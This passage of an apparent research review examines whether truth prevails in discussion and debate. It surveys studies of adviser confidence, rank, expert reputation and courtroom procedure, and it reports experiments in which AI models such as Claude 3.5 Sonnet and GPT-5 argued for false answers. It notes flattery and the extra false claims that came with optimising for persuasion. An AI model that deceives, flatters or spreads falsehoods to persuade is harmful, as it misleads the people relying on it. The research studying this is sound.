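Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested whether this holds when people have something to gain from good advice. They asked 184 people to estimate strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. More accurate estimates improved participants' chances of winning a $100 prize. After each estimate, participants received advice from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen a full-body picture, and could then revise their estimate.

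Some advisers were about 95% confident and others about 30%. For the first five photographs, each adviser was either always right or always wrong, and participants learned the true weight every time. Confidence raised credibility from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 for advisers who were right and lowered it from 2.8 to 2.2 for advisers who were wrong.

The researchers also measured influence as the share of the distance between a participant's first guess and the advice that the participant then moved. Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, hears 170 and changes to 165 has moved 75% of the way. On average, participants moved 84% of the way towards accurate advisers and 54% towards inaccurate ones, and the advisers' confidence made no reliable difference. Advisers with a record of errors may have kept this much influence because participants still believed that these advisers had seen a better picture.

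A second experiment, with 377 people, varied whether participants could find out how accurate their adviser had been. The table shows how far they moved towards the advice.

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% |
| Available for a price | 77% | 54% |
| None | 93% | 60% |

When feedback was free, the difference between confident and unsure advisers could be due to chance. When there was no feedback, people followed the more confident advisers, and advisers who were always wrong had as much influence as those who were always right.

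Feedback on a photograph cost one lottery ticket, and participants could earn at most two tickets per photograph. Of those who had to pay for feedback, 44% bought it at least once. The share was 53% among people with an unsure adviser and 35% among those with a confident one. An adviser's confidence therefore discouraged people from buying the feedback that could have shown it was unjustified. Declining to pay may have been reasonable at that price, but people who never paid were also much more influenced by confident advisers than by unsure ones.

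Sah and colleagues say that records of advisers' performance are often unavailable or hard to get in everyday life, though they don't estimate how often. A jury, for example, may hear a witness only once. Weather forecasters and their listeners, by contrast, can find out within days whether a forecast was right.

Even when a record exists, it is rarely as clear as five hits or five misses in a row. Suppose one adviser is right 70% of the time and another 60%. After ten predictions each, the better adviser will be ahead only about 60% of the time. The worse one will be ahead about 24% of the time, and they will be tied the rest of the time. A client would need a much longer record to be confident of choosing the better adviser.

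### Dominance, rank and reputation

Listeners can also judge a speaker by status, without checking the argument. Bang and Frith mention rank, seniority and experience as traits that people treat as signs of reliability. Someone can also gain status through behaviour alone, within a few minutes of joining a group.

Cameron Anderson and Gavin Kilduff (2009) studied how people with dominant personalities gain influence. In one experiment, small groups solved mathematics problems from a business-school entrance test. Dominant members offered more suggestions, and the rest of the group overestimated how good these members were at mathematics. On 94% of the problems, the group's final answer was the first one anyone proposed.

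Groups do well to keep a first suggestion that is right, so the 94% figure does not by itself show that dominance outweighed correctness. In Pulford and colleagues' experiments, the partners with better evidence also tended to speak first. Speaking first is therefore a useful sign when people speak up because of what they know, but it misleads the group when personality prompts them instead.

Groups can also reject a right answer because the member who gives it has low formal rank. The psychologist Paul Torrance (1954) gave several problems, including the horse-trading puzzle, to three-man bomber crews, in which the pilot ranked highest, then the navigator, then the gunner. Crews were more likely to reject the right answer when it came from the gunner than from the pilot. Torrance could not assign ranks at random, so pilots may also have been more confident or better at explaining themselves.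 And since the puzzle's answer is unusually hard to defend, rank may matter less on problems where a correct member can easily show the others their mistake.

Reputation among experts ought to be a better guide, since colleagues know what good work in their field looks like. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested this in six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 experts in fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity. After brief introductions, the experts privately rated themselves and each other from 0 to 10 on how well they expected each person to answer factual questions about their field. They then answered five to ten such questions in private, saw everyone's answers, discussed them with a facilitator, and answered again in private.

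The experts largely agreed about who would do well. The correlation between their self-ratings and their colleagues' ratings of them ranged from 0.68 to 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match. It was high even in workshops where most people were strangers and had heard each other speak for only about a minute. In every workshop, people gave higher ratings to colleagues with more years of experience.

These ratings were a poor guide to accuracy, and none of their correlations with it differed reliably from zero. The correlations ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 before discussion and from −0.12 to 0.47 afterwards, assuming that a positive figure means better-regarded experts were more accurate.

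However, reputation was probably weakly related to accuracy. The correlation between them was positive in four of the six workshops before discussion and in five afterwards, and with only 13 to 25 people in each workshop, even a moderate correlation could be indistinguishable from chance. The average correlation, weighted by workshop size, is a little under 0.2 both before and after discussion, so differences in reputation account for less than 4% of the variation in accuracy.

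Average accuracy improved after discussion in all six workshops. In one on frog biology, the correlation between reputation and accuracy rose from −0.19 to 0.47, mainly because several of the most experienced people became much more accurate once they clarified the questions and heard other views. Their expertise may have been real but of little use until they understood the questions.

Burgman and colleagues also report that the group's average after discussion was usually at least as accurate as the best-regarded member. But they apparently compared it with that member's answers from before the discussion, which gave the group an advantage. They kept answers private to limit the influence of dominant people, so the study shows that reputation was a poor guide to accuracy but doesn't measure how much it would sway an ordinary meeting.

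### Whether these results conflict with "truth wins"

Many of these results come from questions on which "truth wins" would not apply. Koriat accepts that a sound argument can correct a mistake on an intellective task, but says that neither of his tasks was intellective. The lengths of lines and the positions of cities are matters of fact, but the students had no ruler or map to prove their answers with.

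Discussion can also reduce errors. In *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015), people estimated quantities such as the height of the tallest building, discussed them online and then made second estimates, which were more accurate. If some people guess too high and others too low, moving towards each other can bring them closer to the truth. People who disagree about whether Australia's capital is Sydney or Canberra can't compromise in this way, because there is no answer in between.

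The mathematics problems are harder to reconcile with "truth wins", and Trouche and colleagues think that answer formats explain part of this. Suppose a question has four options, 20% of people understand it, and the rest guess. Another 20% will be right by luck, so half of those with the correct answer will be unable to explain it. They will probably also be unsure, and when they defer to a confident group member, it will look as though the group chose confidence over a good argument.

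To avoid this problem, Trouche and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the person could justify it. In their experiment with ten-year-olds, there were 12 discussions of the bird and bookshelf problems in which someone had the right answer but the most confident child did not. The group chose the right answer in 11 of them. On the stamp problem, whose answer was harder to defend, the group chose the right answer in only 4 of 7 such discussions.

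Lucky guesses are a less convincing explanation for the results on Zarnoth and Sniezek's easy mathematics problems, since people who can solve a problem don't need to guess. But those results come from only seven pairs, some of which may not have included anyone with the right answer.

Trouche and colleagues had good reason to leave out people who could not justify their answers, because they were testing whether groups recognise a sound argument. Real committees include those people, along with members who have a sound argument but are too unsure to voice it. A committee's lone correct member should therefore prevail less often than the students and children in those experiments did, even on the same problems.

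## Experiments on rhetorical skill and the truth of what is argued

Lessons in rhetoric would make a committee member who has the right answer but explains it badly more persuasive, but they would do the same for a colleague with the wrong answer. Whether the lessons would help the committee depends on whose persuasiveness improves more.

### Lectures that only sound good

In 1973, Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor to lecture to 55 psychiatrists, social workers, educators and other professionals. They introduced him as Dr Fox, an authority on applying game theory to the training of doctors. He knew nothing about the subject, and his talk mixed jargon, contradictions and irrelevant jokes. As Knight explains in *The Dr. Fox Effect*, the researchers expected that even experienced students would feel they had learned something from a meaningless lecture if it was impressive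 enough. The audiences rated the talk clear and stimulating.

Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original video to several new groups of students. They tested whether the high ratings came from a habit of agreeing with questionnaires, unfamiliarity with the subject or the speaker's supposed prestige, and the ratings stayed high in every group. But when asked directly about learning, the students did not believe they had learned anything, though they had enjoyed the lecture.

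An entertaining manner can even help people learn. *Boys and girls, please open your textbooks to page 69*, a magazine column by ncbi rofl, reprints the abstract of a follow-up study in which 207 students each watched one of six lectures that differed in how much they covered and how engaging the lecturer was. Students who saw the more engaging lectures scored higher on a 26-question test.

Other researchers have kept a lecture's content fixed and changed only the fluency, with the instructor speaking smoothly to some students and haltingly to others. Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues found that the fluent lecture made students more confident in their learning but did not improve it (*Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*). Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues used a 22-minute lecture and found that students who saw the fluent instructor rated the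 instructor higher but did not consistently do better on the test (*The Effect of Instructor Fluency on Students’ Perceptions of Instructors*).

The students who watched Dr Fox knew they had learned nothing, while Toftness and colleagues' students overestimated what a fluent instructor had taught them. One explanation is that Dr Fox's students could easily tell his talk contained nothing to learn, whereas someone who easily follows a real lecture may mistake that ease for understanding. A debate judge is usually in a similar position to someone at a real lecture, since competent advocates on both sides offer real content.

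### Good argument and persuasive argument

Rhetorical skill also includes choosing what to say. Teachers of argument recommend stating the evidence for a claim and answering objections, but an advocate might worry that doing so loses votes. The communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe tested this by pooling the results of many persuasion experiments in a series of reviews that began in the late 1990s.

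O'Keefe found that messages were more persuasive, on average, when they spelled out their supporting evidence. Messages that raised opposing arguments and refuted them were also more persuasive than messages that ignored the other side. Mentioning an opposing argument without answering it was slightly less persuasive than leaving it out, at least outside advertising. The differences were small, but they suggest that an advocate seldom has to argue badly to persuade.

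These reviews compare better and worse arguments for the same conclusion, so they do not show that true conclusions have an advantage over false ones. The seller of a useless supplement can also cite a trial and answer the obvious objection. If citing evidence and answering objections helps true conclusions more than false ones, it must be because honest advocates have better evidence and better answers.

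People may also agree about the quality of the arguments without agreeing about who won. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, de Wynter and Yuan (2025) asked five professional annotators to assess 51 debates, either between a person and an AI model or between two AI models. The annotators' agreement was 0.86 on features such as whether the reasons were relevant, but only 0.41 on who won, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

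### Giving the same persuader true and false answers

The cleanest way to separate the effect of truth from the effect of rhetorical skill is to have the same persuader argue for both right and wrong answers, assigned at random, and to compare listeners' accuracy with that of people who hear no arguments.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used this design with 1,242 people recruited online. Quiz takers answered ten two-option questions drawn from trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some worked alone, while others could chat with a persuader, either another participant or the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they were promoting. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI, and might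 or might not be helpful.

Quiz takers chose the promoted answer 67.5% of the time when Claude was the persuader and 59.9% of the time when a paid human was. The table shows how often quiz takers were right.

| Persuader | When arguing for the right answer | When arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

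By these figures, quiz takers chose Claude's answer 82% of the time when it was right and 45% of the time when it was wrong, a truth advantage of about 37 points. The paid human persuaders had an advantage of 40 points. Given the quiz takers' baseline accuracy, a persuader they ignored would also have had an advantage of 40 points, so by this measure the arguments did nothing to favour the truth.

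The same figures can also be read more favorably. About 30% of answers would have been wrong without persuasion, and Claude corrected a net 41% or so of those when arguing for the truth. When arguing for a falsehood, it spoiled about 22% of the answers that would have been right. So mistaken people were easier to sway than people who were right. They may also have been less sure of themselves, in which case the difference was due to the listeners' confidence and not to the arguments.

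Both readings have the same practical result for someone who doesn't know whether her persuader is honest. Averaging the two columns gives 70.2% with a human persuader and 68.8% with Claude, so a single adviser who is equally likely to be honest or dishonest doesn't help her.

Quiz takers became warier of the AI. Claude started about 13 points more persuasive than the humans and lost about one point with each question. The decline appeared only when it argued for wrong answers. After staying at least 80% sure of the right answer despite Claude's efforts, quiz takers followed its advice less often on other questions (60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%). Similar experiences with human persuaders made no difference. These analyses of the decline were exploratory, meaning that the researchers had not committed to them before collecting the data.

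In a second study, the AI model DeepSeek v3 was more persuasive than the humans when promoting wrong answers, but the difference for right answers could be due to chance. The humans in that comparison came from the first study, so the comparison is less reliable than the one with Claude.

### Advisers that are always right or always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied how an adviser's past record affects its influence. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge and said how sure they were of each answer. The questions were hard enough that people in a trial run averaged 47%, no better than guessing. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, spending up to five minutes on each, and answered those five again.

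The first four conversations established the adviser's track record. A "helpful" adviser argued for the right answer all four times, a "mixed" one twice, and an "unhelpful" one never. In the fifth, the adviser always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers measured how often participants switched.

They ran four versions:

- In Experiment 1, 123 students talked to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and learned the right answer after each conversation. The fifth question was one they had been very unsure about.
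- In Experiment 2, 128 students did the same without ever learning the right answers.
- In Experiment 3, the researchers randomly decided which of 420 students would get this feedback. The fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser always argued for a falsehood. About half the students received a bare hint instead of a conversation.
- In Experiment 4, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant. The 263 American adults who received advice all got feedback, and the fifth question was one they had been confident about, rightly or wrongly.

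The table shows how often people who had a conversation switched to the adviser's answer on the fifth question.

| Experiment | Feedback | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

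With feedback, people relied much more on an AI adviser that had been right than on one that had been wrong. Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times, in that the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. Sah and colleagues found something similar with fictional human advisers, who kept their influence when participants could not see the advisers' mistakes.

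Feedback did not make people fully resistant to the unhelpful adviser. In Experiment 1, 61% of participants still accepted its answer after learning that its previous four were wrong. Participants had been so unsure of their own answers that the researchers estimated about 40% would have switched by chance. In Experiment 3, where participants were sure of their answers and right, 21% gave in to an adviser that had been exposed as unhelpful, which was not reliably more than would be expected by chance.

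Trust in the AI seems to start high and fall when people see it fail. In the first conversations of Experiment 4, before any adviser had a track record, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, and human advisers persuaded 50%. A good record then helped the AI but did little for the humans. One reason may be that human advisers often gave a bad explanation for a correct answer. When arguing for the truth, they made false statements, such as that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity", in 35% of conversations. GPT-5 did so in about 5%.

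### When the truth had an advantage

Jones and colleagues also tested whether advisers did better when they argued for the truth. In Experiment 1, they did not. On the fifth question, participants accepted 76% of true answers and 82% of false ones, a difference that could be due to chance. In Experiment 4, advisers were reliably more successful with true answers. Human advisers persuaded 65% of people of a true answer and 33% of a false one. For GPT-5 the figures were 78% and 63%, a gap just short of statistical significance. The researchers had planned both tests in advance.

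Participants were confident about the fifth question in Experiment 4 but not in Experiment 1, which suggested that confidence might explain the difference. To check, Jones and colleagues ran an exploratory analysis of 677 conversations, pooled from all four experiments, in which an AI adviser disagreed with the participant. They included each participant's first conversation in every experiment and the fifth in Experiments 1, 2 and 4. They left out the second to fourth conversations because the truth of the advice was tied to the adviser's record, and the fifth conversation in Experiment 3 because the advice was always false.

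Counting only disagreements removes the problem with the quiz, because an adviser whom everybody ignored would persuade nobody, whether the adviser's claims were true or false, and so would have no truth advantage.

The researchers fitted a statistical model to these conversations. It gives the following estimates of how often an AI adviser succeeds.

| Participant's initial confidence | Persuaded of the right answer | Persuaded of the wrong answer | Truth advantage |
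|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | about 1 point |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | about 17 points |

Almost all of the change comes from people who were initially right. The surer they were, the harder they were to mislead, whereas people who were wrong were persuaded about as easily whether or not they were sure. Trouche and colleagues likewise found that confidence in a wrong answer to the Linda puzzle did not stop people from giving it up. A person who is sure and right probably has knowledge that contradicts the adviser, which an unsure person lacks.

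This kind of advantage applies to only some of the questions people need to decide. Participants were at least 90% confident in just 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong. People also tend to seek advice when they are unsure, and the estimated advantage nearly disappears in those cases.

Conversation also seems to matter. In Experiment 3, among participants who received no feedback, advisers won 81% of the early disagreements when they were right and 48% when they were wrong. Bare hints, which only named an answer as correct, succeeded 25% of the time when true and 32% when false. If true answers were just more plausible, true hints should have succeeded more often than false ones. Yet the same participants followed the adviser just as readily on the fifth question, despite its failed deceptions.

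#### Advocates who struggle to lie

Some of the truth advantage may come from the speaker. In Experiment 4, the human advisers answered all the questions before learning which side to argue. When they argued against their own answer, they persuaded 74% of people if the assigned answer was true and 26% if it was false. When they argued for their own answer, the figures were 56% and 43%, a gap that could be due to chance. They were least persuasive when arguing for a false answer that they also believed was false. An experienced advocate might not find this as hard.

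The AI advisers conceded in 8% of the conversations in which they had to defend a falsehood, but in only one of the 1,467 in which they defended the truth. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day for ten days would reach half its final size. The answer is day nine, and a model told to argue for day five conceded 54% of the time. Of the 677 pooled conversations, 12 contained a concession. Removing them weakened the overall truth advantage to just short of statistical significance but strengthened the link with confidence. GPT-5, the newer model, never conceded, although the researchers had by then dropped the questions that caused the most trouble.

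Jones and colleagues also found that flattery in an AI adviser's first message correlated with success, even after they controlled for how the participant had opened the conversation. This does not show that flattery caused the success. Participants who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were harder to persuade, but those who claimed expertise in physics, logic or probability were not.

Participants in these experiments earned nothing for being right, so people with more at stake might resist persuasion better. The figures also come from two models and deliberately difficult questions.

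### More claims, and more false ones

Political arguments rarely have a correct verdict, but the factual claims in them can be true or false. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied the persuasiveness and accuracy of AI models in three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models, and rated it again. The researchers compared these participants with people who had no persuasive conversation. They also used an AI model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims, and validated its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers.

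The researchers gave the models one of eight instructions. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points. Some techniques that psychologists recommend, such as recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than one point. Across the eight instructions, models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims.

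O'Keefe's reviews give reason to expect that stating evidence would help, but not that the evidence would become less accurate, as it did here. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But when the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024 and about 12.5 points less accurate.

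Training a model to persuade had a similar but smaller effect. The researchers built a second model to predict which reply would most change a person's mind, then had the persuader use those predictions to choose from at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the persuasiveness of two open models by 2.3 points and lowered the accuracy of their claims by 2.2 points.

False claims might cause the extra persuasion, since someone who can invent evidence can invent exactly what the listener needs. They might instead be a by-product of making many claims, because a model that tries to supply 25 facts will run out of ones it knows. To test this, the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, and it was no more persuasive than when it followed the ordinary information instruction. This is only weak evidence for the by-product explanation, because the instruction to fabricate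 raised the share of inaccurate claims by just 2.5 percentage points. The researchers found stronger evidence across the conversations as a whole, where inaccurate claims showed no sign of making a model more persuasive after accounting for the total number of claims.

Lying does not appear necessary for persuasion, but optimising for persuasion still produced more falsehoods. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instruction and training would move opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. It would also make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, instead of 5.6 claims with 16% inaccurate. A listener would hear between six and seven false claims instead of about one, but also roughly three times as many accurate ones. Whether she ends up better informed depends on whether she can tell which claims are accurate.

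### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared leading AI models with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They recruited 56 competitive debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the ten policy issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Other persuaders included the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 online workers, and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm.

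| Human persuaders | Change in opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's mind, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Their persuasiveness rose by one point, which could be due to chance.

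A simpler intervention, limiting the AI to human length and speed, removed its advantage over the coached debaters. The debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write replies of 54 words, while the AI had produced 294 words almost instantly. Under these limits, the AI's claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of the AI's lead to the number of claims it can make. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. However, the restriction changed the length, speed and content of the AI's replies all at once. The number of claims also cannot be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters made only about five per conversation and were as persuasive as the restricted AI, which made twelve.

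The two comparisons of AI with paid or expert humans also had different findings about style. Liu and colleagues linked Claude's success to words expressing complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "definitely". In the newer experiments, the AI used fewer such words than the humans, and adjusting for them did not reduce its lead. Sounding certain may help, as it did for the overconfident financial advisers, but an AI can evidently outperform humans without using more of these words.

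Listeners were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether the listener felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with the feeling of having learned a lot. The students who heard fluent lectures had misjudged how much they had learned, and these listeners could also misjudge whether what they had learned was true.

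Persuasion changed what people did as well as the opinions they reported. In a separate experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and a conversation with the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect.

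### What an opponent might have changed

Nobody in these experiments heard a reply from the other side. Even the contest between AI and expert debaters compared separate conversations, each with a single persuader, so the debaters could not point out the AI's mistakes.

A reply would probably have been enough to counter some falsehoods. An opponent could answer the argument that the sourdough reaches half its final size on day five by pointing out that, if it doubles every day, it was half its final size one day before it finished growing. Participants who had to find that objection themselves sometimes failed, but an advocate with an interest in finding it should fail less often. This is Lipman and Seppi's condition that someone must hold the evidence against a false claim and have a reason to use it.

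A false case is harder to answer when it consists of 22 claims, six or seven of which are wrong. The opponent has to find the errors, and refuting each one usually takes longer than making it. A human debater who writes 54 words at a time could spend the whole debate correcting errors instead of presenting her own case. Another AI could keep up, but the judge would have twice as much to read.

An opponent can also be persuasive, and she may be the one who is wrong. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, people working alone were right 70.2% of the time, or odds of about 2.4 to 1. Claude roughly doubled those odds, to 4.7 to 1, when it argued for the right answer, and roughly halved them, to 1.2 to 1, when it argued for the wrong answer. If two copies of Claude argued against each other and each had the same effect as it had alone, the effects would cancel out, and the judge would be right about 70%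 of the time, the same as if she had heard neither.

Debate can improve on that figure only if an opponent weakens a false case more than a true one. An experiment with one persuader cannot measure this difference, however carefully researchers assign the answers. Carro and colleagues found that human judges became more accurate after hearing two opposed advocates but not after questioning one, which suggests that an opponent can have this effect.

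## Mock trials and competing experts in the laboratory

Courts relied on opponents to expose weak cases long before psychologists tested the idea. Under adversarial procedure, as in England and the United States, the parties' lawyers question most of the witnesses. Under inquisitorial procedure, associated with continental Europe, the trial judge leads the inquiry and asks most of the questions. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, write that the main argument for adversarial procedure is that the parties know more about their own dispute, and the main argument for inquisitorial procedure is that an idealised court is neutral. In their model, the adversarial court relies on the most favourable evidence from each party, the inquisitorial court relies on the average of the evidence, and neither always does better.

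### How hard partisans look for evidence

In the early 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker began comparing adversarial and nonadversarial procedures in the laboratory. Supporters of adversarial procedure had long argued that partisans search harder for facts. Lind, Thibaut and Walker tested this in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (1973). They had 104 first-year law students act as lawyers in a case about a man who stabbed a friend with a piece of glass after the friend had knocked him down. The issue was whether he had acted in self-defence.

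The students bought facts about the case with points that they wanted to keep, and each additional fact took more points. They then chose which to pass on to the court. Half worked for a client and expected more money if the client won. The researchers told the other half to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. They also controlled how many of the facts favoured each student's side. The table shows the average number of facts the students bought.

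| Share of facts favouring the student's side | Working for a client | Working for the court |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 26.0 | 20.3 |
| 50% | 21.0 | 22.6 |
| 75% | 18.3 | 23.0 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically reliable. Partisans searched harder when they were losing, but not otherwise.

Students working for a client reported almost nothing that hurt the client. When the available facts split 25–75 between the two sides, the facts reported by two students working for the court also split 25–75, but those reported by two opposing partisans split roughly 36–64. The difference is explained by the extra searching of partisans with the weaker side. When facing another partisan, they bought 27.5 facts on average, about 7 of them favourable, while those with the stronger side bought 17, about 13 of them favourable. If each student reports only the favourable facts, the court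 receives a 35–65 split.

Lind and colleagues see this as a safeguard for cases where the first facts an investigation turns up happen to be atypical. They acknowledge that when those facts are typical, it makes the stronger case look weaker than it is. The court also did not receive more information overall from partisans. Pairs of partisans presented 18 or 19 different facts and pairs working for the court presented about 20, with no reliable difference.

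When only one of the two students was a partisan, the evidence leaned towards that student's client by 8 to 13 percentage points, whichever side the facts favoured. The neutral student passed on facts for both sides, and so did not offset the partisan's bias.

In their 1977 review of Thibaut and Walker's book *Procedural Justice*, Diamond and Zeisel doubt that real lawyers would behave like these students, who had only one case. A busy public defender with a weak case might settle it and spend the time on a more promising one.

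### Whether hearing two sides offsets a prejudice

Thibaut and Walker's group also tested whether having opposing sides present the evidence protects a decision from the judge's expectations. They first had half the participants read a series of cases in which the conduct was usually unlawful. All participants then heard 50 short factual statements about a new case, 25 suggesting that the act was lawful and 25 that it was not. Some heard all 50 from one presenter, while others heard one set from a defence presenter and the other from a prosecution presenter.

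Participants who had read the earlier cases were more likely to give a guilty verdict, but the effect was smaller when two opposed presenters divided the statements between them. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that people discount what partisans say but are less critical of a presenter who seems balanced. The side that spoke last also had more influence in the experiment, which is a problem for any procedure with a fixed speaking order.

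These results show whether people resisted an expectation, not whether they judged correctly, because the case had 25 statements on each side and no clearly right verdict. People who have just learned that such acts are usually unlawful also have some reason to expect the next one to be unlawful, even if a court would want them to set that expectation aside.

Diamond and Zeisel's main objection is that the "inquisitorial" version in these experiments was sometimes a parody. In one experiment, the judge received information only by questioning the parties and stopped after deciding the facts were sufficient. In real European courts, lawyers for both sides propose evidence and can question witnesses after the judge has finished. The experiments therefore compare two extremes, and the best procedure might lie between them.

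### Who holds the hidden fact

In Thibaut and Walker's experiments, the students could buy any fact they could afford. In a real dispute, one party may know something damaging and keep quiet about it. *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (Block, Parker and colleagues, 2000) tested which procedure better reveals such facts. The litigants did not all have the same information, and those caught embellishing or falsifying it forfeited everything they stood to gain.

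Inquisitorial procedure did better when only one party knew about the hidden fact, and adversarial procedure did better when the opponent had some clue to it. This may be because an opponent without a clue doesn't know what to ask, and so gains little from the right to ask questions. The result also fits the economic models, in which rival advocates inform a judge only if one of them has the relevant evidence.

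In a litigation experiment, Guerra, Massenot and colleagues (2022) found that parties spent less under inquisitorial procedure than under adversarial procedure, which is consistent with Tullock's criticism that adversarial procedure is wasteful. However, parties also settled fewer cases under inquisitorial procedure.

### Two experts, one of whom gains from mistakes

Boudreau and McCubbins measured accuracy with two-choice mathematics problems from the SAT, a US college entrance test. Their participants, 324 university students, had 60 seconds for each problem. They gained 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one, and could leave a problem blank without penalty.

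Students in the control group worked alone. In the other conditions, the researchers picked two participants for each problem, showed them the right answer and had each recommend "a" or "b" to the rest. One of these experts gained 50 cents for every student who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every one who answered wrongly. The other gained from wrong answers and lost from right ones. Everybody knew about this arrangement, but the students did not know which expert was which. The experts were anonymous and changed from problem to problem, so they could not build reputations.

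The researchers then added features that courts also have, in simplified form:

- In the penalty conditions, an expert who lied lost $1, $5 or $15. With the usual 11 students listening, the misleading expert could gain at most $5.50, so a lie could still pay under the smallest penalty but not under the largest.
- In the verification conditions, the researchers replaced false statements with the right answer, either every time or half the time. In some versions, an expert whose lie they replaced also lost $1 or $2.
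- In the reasons conditions, each expert could argue for an answer up to three times and respond to the other. Experts chose from a list of sound and unsound reasons or wrote their own, and students read the transcript before answering.

The paper reports accuracy as changes relative to the control group. Its estimates imply that a student working alone had about a 40% chance of answering a typical problem correctly, and the table adds each change to that figure. The last column compares earnings per problem with those of students working alone.

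| Condition | Chance of a right answer | Change in earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 40% | |
| Two experts, not both truthful | 54% | −1.5 cents |
| Two experts, both truthful | over 90% | +23.5 cents |
| $1 penalty for lying | 91% | +22.9 cents |
| $15 penalty for lying | 96% | +28.7 cents |
| Verification half the time | 63% | +0.3 cents |
| Verification half the time, $1 penalty | 86% | +18.8 cents |
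| Verification every time | 94% | +24.0 cents |
| Experts exchange reasons for free | 84% | +12.5 cents |
| Experts pay $1 for each reason | 83% | +14.8 cents |

Students working alone seem to do worse than a coin toss because the accuracy figures count blanks as wrong. Accuracy can therefore rise just because people guess more often. Guessing between two answers wins 50 cents as often as it loses 50 cents, so it doesn't change average earnings. That makes earnings the better test of whether students learned anything.

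By that test, competition alone did little when the experts disagreed. The rise from 40% to 54% could be due to chance, and earnings did not rise. Students benefited when both experts told the truth, which happened because the misleading expert did not always lie. The students seem to have assumed that two experts who agreed must be right, which was a good rule because both experts lied on only two occasions.

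This helps explain why the paper's abstract says that competition by itself improves decisions, while its results section says that competition tends not to help. Overall accuracy rose reliably, but earnings rose by an average of only 5.6 cents, which was just short of statistical significance. Most of the benefit came from problems on which the experts did not give the jurors conflicting advice.

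Penalties worked by changing what the experts said, raising the chance that an expert told the truth by 41 to 45 percentage points. A $1 penalty was about as effective as a $15 one. The threat of verification without a penalty did not reliably make experts more truthful.

The condition in which the experts exchanged reasons is the closest to a debate. The helpful expert always told the truth and the misleading one always lied, so students faced a disagreement every time. They were still right about 84% of the time, compared with 54% when experts disagreed without giving reasons, and they also earned more. The exact gap is uncertain because students saw different problems in different conditions and the researchers adjusted for difficulty. But the result is good evidence that reasons can help a judge tell which of two opposed experts is right, even when the judge knows nothing else about them.

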